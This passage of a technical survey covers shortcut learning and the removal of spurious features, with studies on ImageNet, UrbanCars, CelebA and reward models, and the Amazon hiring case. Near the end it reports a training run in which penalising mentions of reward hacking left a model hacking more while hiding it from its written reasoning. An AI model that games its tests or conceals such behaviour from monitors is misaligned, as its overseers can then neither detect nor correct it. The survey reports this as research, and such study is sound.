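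Heat maps have a similar problem, because the user has to look at images that contain a hospital tag to see a model's reliance on it. Even then, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it, and didn't reliably show reliance on the blur. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown spurious correlations.

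People seem to do better when they see one internal feature at a time. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied principal component analysis to a network's internal features for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They showed a person ten components per class, each with the five training images that activated it most, heat maps, and an artificial image generated to activate it. The person marked a component as spurious if these consistently showed something other than the object itself. One component for "hummingbird", for example, showed a bird feeder, and four different classifiers labeled photographs of feeders without birds as hummingbirds.

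Each class took about 45 seconds, so the whole search took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. That is little time for a dataset of this size, but the search relied on an easy question. Most people know that a feeder isn't part of a hummingbird, but far fewer could say which marks on a knee X-ray matter.

Other searches of ImageNet produced different lists. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), five crowdworkers judged whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to every class, and the workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs, across 357 classes, to be spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for features strong enough to trigger a class without the object, yet still found some that an earlier search had missed.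 *Salient ImageNet* also warns that its method may miss signals with no particular place in the image, such as gender or race.

### Training models that use other reasons

Inspecting one model shows only the features that this model uses. Find-another-explanation, the method from Ross and colleagues mentioned earlier, produces several models that rely on different features:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
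2. In each training example, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, for instance those at least 67% as large as the largest.
3. Train a new model with the gradient penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the new model's most important inputs to the marks, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.
5. Show all the models to an expert, who chooses the one with the best reasons.

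On the combined flower and tumour measurements, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models did worse in training but better on test data without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although nobody had marked the grey squares. After further repetitions, some models eventually relied on the squares again. On online posts about atheism and Christianity, successive models relied on different words, and their test accuracy was unstable.

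This requires a training run for each model, plus the expert's time. The expert is essential because the procedure blocks whatever the previous models used, even if that was the intended rule. Ross and colleagues could see which models were better because they had test data without the shortcut. Without such data, the expert has only the explanations to judge by, and these can be hard to read when the inputs are single pixels. Ross and colleagues also suggest labelling the examples on which the models disagree, which would make the search for features to name a way of choosing new data too.

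### Asking a language model for candidates

The easiest approach is to ask a language model what usually goes wrong. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) asked one to list possible spurious correlations in classifying natural images and got concepts like "background", "texture" and "resolution". It then asked for specific descriptions of each, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach".

They used these descriptions while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that scores how well images match captions. They added captions such as "a photo of a cat in the mountains" and penalised changes in how the model matched images to them. The penalty excludes captions that name the image's correct class, so it mainly stops the model from learning new links between backgrounds and the wrong classes.

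After fine-tuning on ImageNet, without any Waterbirds images, the model scored 40.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds. The original CLIP scored 25.9%, standard fine-tuning 27.1%, and FLYP, a fine-tuning method meant to keep the model robust, 21.5%. A generic list can therefore help, at least when the shortcut is as common as the background. But the language model never saw the dataset, and such a list seems unlikely to include agar.

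*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a particular model's behaviour instead. It generated explanations for how a reward model scored 50 pairs of replies, tested them with edited replies, and grouped the explanations that passed into six possible biases. These included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data that targeted the biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance.

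Language models can also judge candidate features found by other methods. In SHIFT, a person read sparse autoencoder features and picked the irrelevant ones to ablate. Karvonen and colleagues gave this job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed Claude the five passages that most activated each feature and the five tokens the feature most promoted, and asked it to rate how closely the feature related to gender and to profession. Claude often gave related features a rating of zero. After the researchers adjusted the prompt using 60 examples they had labelled themselves, Claude's agreement with them was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

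That is only moderate agreement, but the SHIFT scores of different autoencoders with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81. This is good evidence that the cheaper, unfiltered version can rank autoencoders. It is weaker evidence that a language model can find an unknown shortcut, because someone had already named gender as the unwanted feature and the unfiltered version selects features using a classifier trained to predict it.

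### Starting from the model's mistakes

If a shortcut causes a model's mistakes, those mistakes should have something in common, so slice discovery algorithms group similar examples on which the model does badly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed such groups to 15 people and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. They then tested each of the 180 descriptions by checking the detector on other photographs that matched it.

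People's descriptions were more likely to be correct when they saw the algorithms' groups than when they saw a random sample of mistakes. However, a description that fitted more of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct. For instance, most images in a group of missed stop signs might show snow, even if the model finds most stop signs in snow. People also often described the same group differently. An obvious pattern in the mistakes is therefore a hypothesis that the developer has to test.

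Alavi automates both steps in a mistake-driven version of a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn):

1. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out images that the model gets wrong or is least sure about, and the 500 training images that it gets right most confidently.
2. Have one model caption the images, and use CLIP to find concepts that are more common in one set than in the other.
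3. Have a language model turn the differences into hypotheses, and drop any about the object itself.
4. Add or remove each suspected feature by editing images, and check whether this changes the model's score more than a control edit does.
5. Retrain the model with the confirmed features randomised, and repeat.

On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbirds were over water, compared with none of the confidently classified ones. The held-out images made this easier, because half of their landbirds are over water. These are the features that the procedure named on each benchmark:

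| Benchmark | Known spurious features | What the procedure named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Background | Background |
| Waterbirds with added watermarks | Background, watermark | Both, but in one run the watermark only in the second round |
| UrbanCars (city or country cars) | Background, nearby object | Both |
| CelebA | Gender | Gender |
| Spawrious (dogs), one location per breed in most images | Location | Location |
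| Spawrious, two locations per breed | Location | Vague backgrounds and the dog's pose, counted as a miss |

In the last case, the model made at most five mistakes per class on the held-out images, which came from the same locations as the training images, so the procedure had almost no failures to learn from. On CelebA, a safety check discarded the hypothesis about men because 11 of 33 edits seemed to have changed the person's hair colour or identity. That left a hypothesis about beards and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums.

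Alavi also fixed keyword lists in advance to score the hypotheses. In the one run scored on every benchmark, the procedure found the shortcuts on two of five datasets (counting both versions of Spawrious as one), or on four if plurals such as "watermarks" counted as matches.

The control edits were too weak because they only changed the brightness or blurred the image slightly. Alavi later tried placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30. The test images already had extremely high or low scores, so almost any large edit moved the scores back towards the average. When a real edit also had to beat a placebo, the test confirmed no placebos and still confirmed all the original findings. Alavi made this change after seeing the results, but the real effects were much larger than the placebo effects, so the findings are probably sound.

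A bigger limitation is that the procedure relied on prepared edits for the bird and car benchmarks. A language model matched each hypothesis to one of three edits (changing the background, the watermark or the nearby object) or to none. In the first round, the test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses that had a match, so we don't know how well it would reject a plausible but false one. When an image generator made the edits instead, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. Testing candidates is harder than finding them, which took about a quarter of an hour on one graphics processor.

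### Predicting what a model will learn

Finding the unwanted feature before training would be better. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when harmless-looking fine-tuning data would give a language model a new preference, for example for pandas. They had removed anything related to pandas from the data, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found a problem.

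Their method averages the original model's activations over the training examples. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while the model answers a question such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the answers shift towards pandas, the method predicts that training will have the same effect. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Answer | Before training | Predicted | After training |
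| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but is far too small, and the last has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't do before knowing the outcome. The method used about a fifth as much computation as fine-tuning, but every training example came from a set designed to produce the preference. Predicting the effect of a mixture with ordinary data would be harder. The method can also screen only for behaviours that someone already suspects, because someone had to think of asking about pandas.

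### Deciding which candidates are spurious

Even a complete list of the features a model uses wouldn't show which ones to remove. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. For familiar objects, a simple rule can replace the expert, such as the crowdworkers' rule that anything outside the main object is spurious. But that rule would also exclude an elephant's habitat, which helped to identify animals in Gao and colleagues' wildlife photographs.

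Language models make mistakes here too. The filter in Alavi's procedure is meant to keep properties of the object off the list of suspected unwanted features. On CelebA it classified blonde hair as context, although hair colour is what the classifier has to recognise. A person who knows the task would catch this error immediately.

Other cases depend on what the developer wants. One of the six biases in *RewardExplainer* is a preference for replies that put numbers on their uncertainty. The developer should train this preference away if the numbers only make a reply look rigorous, but might want to keep it if the model is meant to say how confident it is.

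## When the list of named features is incomplete

Any search for shortcuts may miss some, and removing only the ones it finds can do harm. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one shortcut often made models rely more on another.

### Cars with two shortcuts

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model must tell city cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). Each car stands in front of a city or country scene, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and the object, independently, also matches in 95%. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the images, or 20 of the 8,000.

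A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way got 97.6% of images right when the test set had the same mix of groups as the training set. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the background, the object or both were misleading, compared with the same model's accuracy on the training mix.

| Method | Shortcut labelled in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
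| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsetting | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsetting | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsetting | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With labels for only one shortcut, both methods did much better when that shortcut was misleading, but the loss from the other shortcut at least doubled. Li and colleagues tried four methods with each of the two labels, and the loss from the unlabelled shortcut grew in all eight cases. It grew least when they retrained only the last layer. Some of the harm from subsetting may come from the smaller dataset, because balancing the backgrounds leaves only 800 images. But group DRO uses all the images, and the same pattern appears.

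Labelling both shortcuts mostly solved the problem, but subsetting then left only 80 images, and accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

Methods that infer the groups did no better. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to a first model's mistakes, reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds to 8.1 points when the first model trained for one pass through the data, but the loss from misleading objects rose to 13.3. With two passes, the losses were 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects. The results differ because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times, so the first model's mistakes point to different shortcuts depending on when its training stops. After one pass, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

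### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the validation photographs of cartons have one, and a standard ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced the network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points. Even CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when they had a watermark. The web images used to train some versions of CLIP also include watermarked cartons.

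Li and colleagues then tried to remove ImageNet shortcuts by editing photographs. One edit repaints them in other styles so that texture no longer predicts the class. It reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. They suggest that repainting makes the watermark stand out more. This increase is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so six points is three images. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were also small.

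Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method helps when edits interfere with one another, but the developer must know every type of shortcut in advance, so it doesn't help when the list is incomplete.

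### When removing a shortcut changes the answer

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model. Call a shortcut *covered* if the developer's edits randomise it, so that it agrees with the answer only half the time. For any group of examples in which the core feature is correct, the model's margin is

core strength + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the answer − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that disagree

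The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. A feature's strength is log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the answer.

These strengths add because the model treats each feature as separate evidence. If two answers are equally common, a feature that is right 95% of the time makes the answer it indicates 19 times as likely as the other. When features are independent given the answer, these odds multiply, so their logarithms add. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these strengths. A randomised feature gives even odds, so its strength is log 1 = 0.

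Suppose the visible shape of a bird indicates the right label in 90% of photographs, the background in 95% and a watermark in 92%. Their strengths are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.44. These are the margins when the bird's shape indicates the right label:

| Covered | Nothing misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.58 | 1.70 | 2.70 | −3.19 |
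| Background | 4.64 | 4.64 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Watermark | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Before any edits, the model correctly classifies a photograph with a misleading watermark because the bird and the background together outweigh the watermark (2.20 + 2.94 − 2.44 = 2.70). Covering the background removes its 2.94, and the model then gets the photograph wrong because the bird alone is weaker than the watermark (2.20 − 2.44 = −0.24). In general, covering a shortcut makes the model misclassify a group it previously got right exactly when the shortcut favors the correct answer in that group and the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's strength.

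The worst group is always one where every uncovered shortcut misleads. Its margin is the core strength minus the strengths of all the uncovered shortcuts, so covering another shortcut can only raise it. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, but it may not rise either. In the example, covering the background raises the lowest margin from −3.19 to −0.25, so the model still gets the worst group wrong, and the number of groups it gets wrong rises from one to two. A developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would see neither change.

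The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. In all eight cases where Li and colleagues labelled one of the two shortcuts, accuracy rose on images where both shortcuts were misleading, even though it fell on images where only the unlabelled one was misleading.

Covering every shortcut isn't always necessary, because the model gets every group right once the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined. If the bird's shape were right 93% of the time, its strength would be 2.59, and covering the background would be enough. Covering the strongest shortcuts first minimizes the number that have to be covered. But weak shortcuts can add up. Three shortcuts that are each right only 70% of the time have a combined strength of 2.54, more than the original 2.20 for the bird's shape.

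### The same problem with names and with edits

Alavi states the theorem for edited training data, so adding data doesn't avoid the problem by itself. Naming the background and deleting it from the model's inputs would give the same margins, because the weights on the bird and the watermark would be the same.

The earlier three-feature model behaves similarly. At first, an example with only s₂ flipped scores 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the model classifies it correctly. After the developer either names s₁ or adds an example with only s₁ flipped, the score falls to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, a tie. Khani and Liang had already shown for regression that removing one spurious feature can hurt some groups.

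The theorem assumes that the developer edits every training example. If only half are edited, the background in the bird example still agrees with the label in about 72.5% of the training data, which gives it a strength of about 0.97. The margin for photographs with a misleading watermark is then about 2.20 + 0.97 − 2.44 = 0.72, so the model still classifies them correctly. In Alavi's simulations, 98% of the predicted failures occurred when all examples were edited, but only 35% when half were. Partial editing causes fewer of these failures because the model still relies somewhat on the covered shortcut. But when both shortcuts mislead, the margin in this example is about −1.21, which is worse than with full editing.

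### Tests on deep networks

Neural networks aren't linear, and shortcuts in real images may not be independent. Alavi therefore tested the rule on small photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. A normally trained network classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of the images in its worst group.

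Alavi trained networks with every combination of covered shortcuts and compared accuracy before and after covering one more. Most of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the direction the theory predicts. When the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the correct answer and another still pointed to a wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. With all four covered, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9%, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 26 points to 73.0%. This is about as well as the network can do from the animal alone, so the lost 26 points had come from the shortcuts.

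Further coverage lowered scores by an average of 8.5 points in groups where only covered shortcuts mislead the network, contrary to the prediction that these groups would be unaffected. Alavi attributes this to photographs in which the animal itself is hard to recognise, where the network had been using the remaining shortcuts to get the right answer.

Another experiment added four more shortcuts, bringing the total to eight, but the edits covered only the original four. Alavi then measured accuracy on the 15 groups in which at least one new shortcut misled and the original four all agreed with the answer. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%, with significant drops in 11 groups and no increases. If the shortcuts are about equally strong, this is because the edits removed the influence of four shortcuts that indicated the right answer. When two of the new shortcuts misled, for example,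 six shortcuts indicated the right answer and two the wrong one before the edits, but only two indicated each afterward. The four groups without a significant drop were those with only one misleading shortcut, where the other three new shortcuts still indicated the right answer.

This failure would be easy to miss. The network with four covered shortcuts got 99.2% of ordinary test images right, and 100% of images in which only the covered shortcuts were misleading. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues more generally that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't establish that it uses relevant features instead.

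The harm can also be small when the core feature is strong. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds and fine-tuned a network that had already trained on ImageNet. Covering the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and covering the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But an incomplete list was still much better here than no list. Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and covering both features raised it to 98.2%.

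### Noticing that a shortcut is missing from the list

A developer might check for remaining shortcuts by randomising suspected features one at a time to see whether the model's answers change. This can fail when several shortcuts duplicate one another. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and two shortcuts have strength 0.8 each. When all three agree, the margin is their sum, 2.6. Flipping either shortcut alone lowers the margin to 1, so the answer stays the same, and the developer might conclude that the model uses neither. Flipping both lowers the margin to −0.6, and the model answers incorrectly.

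In the eight-shortcut experiment, randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the original network's answers. A check based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A check based on how far the model's score moved, even when the answer stayed the same, found all eight in every run. Checking scores is therefore better, but it only works for features that somebody has thought to vary.

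### When the list of core features is incomplete

A developer may instead list the features that the model should use, but this list can also be incomplete. The penalties that Hong and colleagues studied exempt the listed core features and discourage the use of any other feature, whether or not it is a shortcut.

A small example shows when this works. Let the correct answer be c + u₁ + u₂, where only c is on the list, and let s be a shortcut. If s is simply a copy of c in the training data, the model can use c at no cost, so the penalty drives the weight on s to zero. Now suppose that s equals u₁ + u₂ in the training data:

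| Penalty on the unlisted features | Weights on u₁, u₂, s |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 |

With a penalty on absolute weights, using u₁ and u₂ adds 2 to the penalty, while using s adds 1. With a penalty on squared weights, the total is smallest when the prediction is spread over all three, but s still gets the most weight.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with linear models. The penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with listed features, but quickly became less effective as its correlation with unlisted features grew. They also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the answer.

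One method worked in all three cases. It divides the penalty on each feature by the feature's estimated effect on the answer. Hong and colleagues set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the penalty on the shortcut was 1,000 times as strong. In the small example, the shortcut's weight would fall to about 0.002. Setting the effects this way amounts to naming the shortcut, and it worked even though some core features were missing from the list. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the effects accurately, which is hard without already knowing which feature is the shortcut.

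The results were less encouraging outside linear models. In a small neural network, penalties on the first layer failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with listed features, perhaps because later layers can magnify a small weight. On the task of detecting contradictions between sentences, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made predictions worse.

### Reward models with several biases

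Reward models can have many biases at once, such as preferences for length, flattery and confident wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for length alone can lead training to exploit other biases instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. This requires the reward model to rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. Even if the reward model relies on flattery no more than before, a language model trained to raise its score may flatter more once padding no longer earns a higher score.

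Correcting several biases together can also have unexpected results. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons linked to several named biases. This improved accuracy on pairs where the better reply was shorter, had less overlap or had fewer exclamation marks, but reduced it on pairs where the better reply had fewer paragraphs. Adjusting the paragraph neurons did help on separate alignment tests, so the problem may come from interactions between the corrections. *MiMu* (2025), which deals with multiple shortcuts in image and text models, suggests one way this could happen. A single token may carry information from several shortcuts, so a method that works on whole tokens can't treat them separately.

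### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring project is a real case of an incomplete list. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building a system since 2014 to give job applicants one to five stars. The system had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system wasn't rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way.

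People familiar with the project told Reuters that Amazon's recruiting system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral, but the same people said the system might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. For instance, it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Few people would think to put those on a list of words that reveal gender, and deleting them would also remove information about what a candidate had done.

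It isn't clear that the system relied more on such verbs after the edit, so this is evidence that lists can be incomplete, but not that Amazon's correction strengthened another shortcut. Besides being biased, the system returned results almost at random, Reuters reported. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon dropped the system by early 2017 because the company couldn't rule out other forms of discrimination.

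## When the named feature is wrong or only partly spurious

Naming can also go wrong with features that are on the list. Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy if it made up for something missing from the training data. A developer can mark the wrong part of an image, or penalise a model for mentioning a behaviour but not for the behaviour itself. A similar problem with adding data is the false accept, in which an edit changes the true answer but the example keeps its old label.

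### Removing a spurious feature that fills a gap

In the two-feature example from Khani and Liang given earlier, the training data contain no information about the second core feature, z₂, so a model without the spurious feature s gives z₂ a weight of 0 by default. A model with s behaves as if it gave z₂ a weight of α, because s depends partly on z₂. The correct weight is 2, so removing s makes the model less accurate whenever α is closer to 2 than 0 is.

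A guess can be good for one feature and bad for another. Suppose there are three core features, all with a correct weight of 2, and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The model without s learns weights of 2, 0 and 0, and the model with s behaves as if its weights were 2, 2 and −2. These are the average squared errors when each feature that varies has a variance of 1:

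| What varies in the test group | Error with s | Error without s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only z₂ | 0 | 4 |
| Only z₃ | 16 | 4 |
| z₂ and z₃, independently | 16 | 8 |

Removing s therefore hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps people who differ mainly in z₃. If z₂ and z₃ vary independently, removing s raises the average error only when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

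Khani and Liang prove that two obvious checks aren't enough to predict whether removing a spurious feature will help or hurt. Even if a developer knows exactly how the core features determine both the answer and the spurious feature, removal can help on one test set and hurt on another. The exception is a spurious feature that is just a multiple of the answer, where removal never helps. Knowing how often the spurious feature and the answer occur together isn't enough either, even if the two are unrelated in both training and testing, because the effect also depends on which combinations of core features the training data include.

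All this assumes that s keeps its relation to the core features at test time. If someone can change s independently, the model without s has the lower worst-case error.

Khani and Liang looked for the same effect in photographs from CelebA. They trained two versions of a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version received only the photograph, and the other also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings, which was the spurious feature.

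| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earring label | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earring label lowered average accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. Accuracy fell in the two groups where earrings and lipstick are both present or both absent, which make up about two thirds of the photographs. A developer who cares about worst-group accuracy would still remove the label. The version with the label was also fragile, since its accuracy fell to 66.7% when each photograph was paired with the earring label that gave the worse result.

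Removing a spurious feature may lower accuracy mainly when the dataset is small. In another test, the network had to read the left of two digits, and the right digit matched it in 90% of images. With 1,000 labelled images, removing the label of the right digit lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. The difference shrank as the number of labelled images grew, as the theory predicts, because more data leave less missing information for the spurious feature to supply.

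Detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia is a more complicated case. The named features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "straight", which Khani and Liang replaced with a placeholder. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy varied much less between terms. The largest gap between any two terms fell from 70.1 points to 28.4 on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 on non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on non-toxic comments but falling by 40 on toxic ones.

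Identity terms are only partly spurious here, like the habitats in the wildlife photographs. Some comments are toxic when they are about one group of people but not another, so replacing the term removes part of the evidence. Some labels are also biased, such as the one marking "username is gay" as toxic. Some of the 40-point loss may therefore come from predictions that no longer match biased labels, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell how much.

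Removing the hair-colour label also made the lipstick classifier rely slightly more on earrings. When the classifier had labels for both features, choosing the worse earring label for each photograph lowered its accuracy by 15.4 points. Removing the hair-colour label increased this loss to 16.8 points and reduced accuracy on people with only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. The same pattern was much stronger in UrbanCars.

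Khani and Liang's remedy is *robust self-training*, which tries to keep the benefit of the spurious feature without using it at test time:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Have this model predict answers for a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, which never receives the spurious feature, on the labelled examples and these predictions.

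In the two-feature example, the new model learns weights of 2 and α directly, so it no longer needs s. In linear regression with more unlabelled examples than core features, it makes exactly the same predictions as the original model. On CelebA, with 50,000 unlabelled photographs, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy (83.2%) and kept nearly all the gain for people with only earrings (58.7%). It helped less with the toxic comments, where accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.6%.

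Self-training also preserves bad guesses. In the three-feature example, the new model would learn weights of 2, 2 and −2, so it would still do badly on people who differ in z₃. On CelebA, however, the new model did much better than the original on the worst group, which the linear theory doesn't predict. Developers would therefore have to check the results for each group rather than rely on the theory.

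### Marking the wrong place

A mask can be wrong even when the developer marks exactly the region an expert would choose. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays. They combined images from two hospital datasets and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one dataset and 10% from the other, and they reversed these proportions for testing. Earlier work had found that networks trained on such data often looked at the patient's shoulder, so Viviano and colleagues drew a circle inside the edges of the image and marked everything outside it as irrelevant.

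In a second task, the networks had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Here the relevant regions were boxes that marked the signs of pneumonia. The researchers compared ordinary training with several ways of using the marks:

- The *gradient penalty* is the one from Ross and colleagues, which penalises sensitivity to pixels outside the relevant region.
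- *GradMask* is similar, but penalises the gradient of the difference between the network's two outputs.
- *ActDiff* shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the shuffled and original images.
- *Masked training* uses only the shuffled images in training and the original images in testing.

The results below are given as AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. "Overlap" measures, from 0 to 1, how well the most important pixels in the network's gradient map match the relevant region.

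| Method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

When the condition was unrelated to the hospital or the direction, ordinary training scored 0.93 and 0.76. Most of the methods recovered some of the loss, but models with better-placed attention did not reliably score better. Masked training was best at recognising an enlarged heart on the reversed test data, although its gradient maps matched the circle no better than those of an ordinary network. For pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than chance. ActDiff scored highest, with slightly less overlap than ordinary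 training.

The same methods behaved as expected on artificial images. The networks had to count crosses, and a small box in one corner revealed the answer in training. Networks that focused more on the crosses also did better in testing. The box was separate from the crosses, so marking the crosses was enough to exclude it. An X-ray's direction, by contrast, changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so the shortcut is also present inside the marked region. Viviano and colleagues also suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the region and then respond to similar patterns outside it at test time.

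Some methods lowered performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia data where direction and disease were unrelated, masked training reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.50, and ActDiff reduced it to 0.60. The two gradient methods barely changed it, each scoring 0.75. A developer who marks a region only on suspicion therefore risks much more with some methods than with others.

The study's training sets were small, with 5,542 images for the heart task and 2,696 for pneumonia, and the reversal of the correlation was extreme. Viviano and colleagues say that other settings need testing before anyone concludes that attention and generalisation are unrelated. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for both masked training and the gradient penalty on the heart task. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation images in which the correlation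 was already reversed, so a developer without such images would probably do worse.

### Penalising the mention of a behaviour

It's easy to confuse a language model's behaviour with a sign of that behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when a model is about to exploit a flaw in its tests, the plan often appears there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for such behaviour accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and concern a small training run that was not part of any production model.

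During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by the model's language would have seen a large improvement. But solution characteristics associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

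A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose a hack always passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and the penalty for mentioning a hack is 0.5.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
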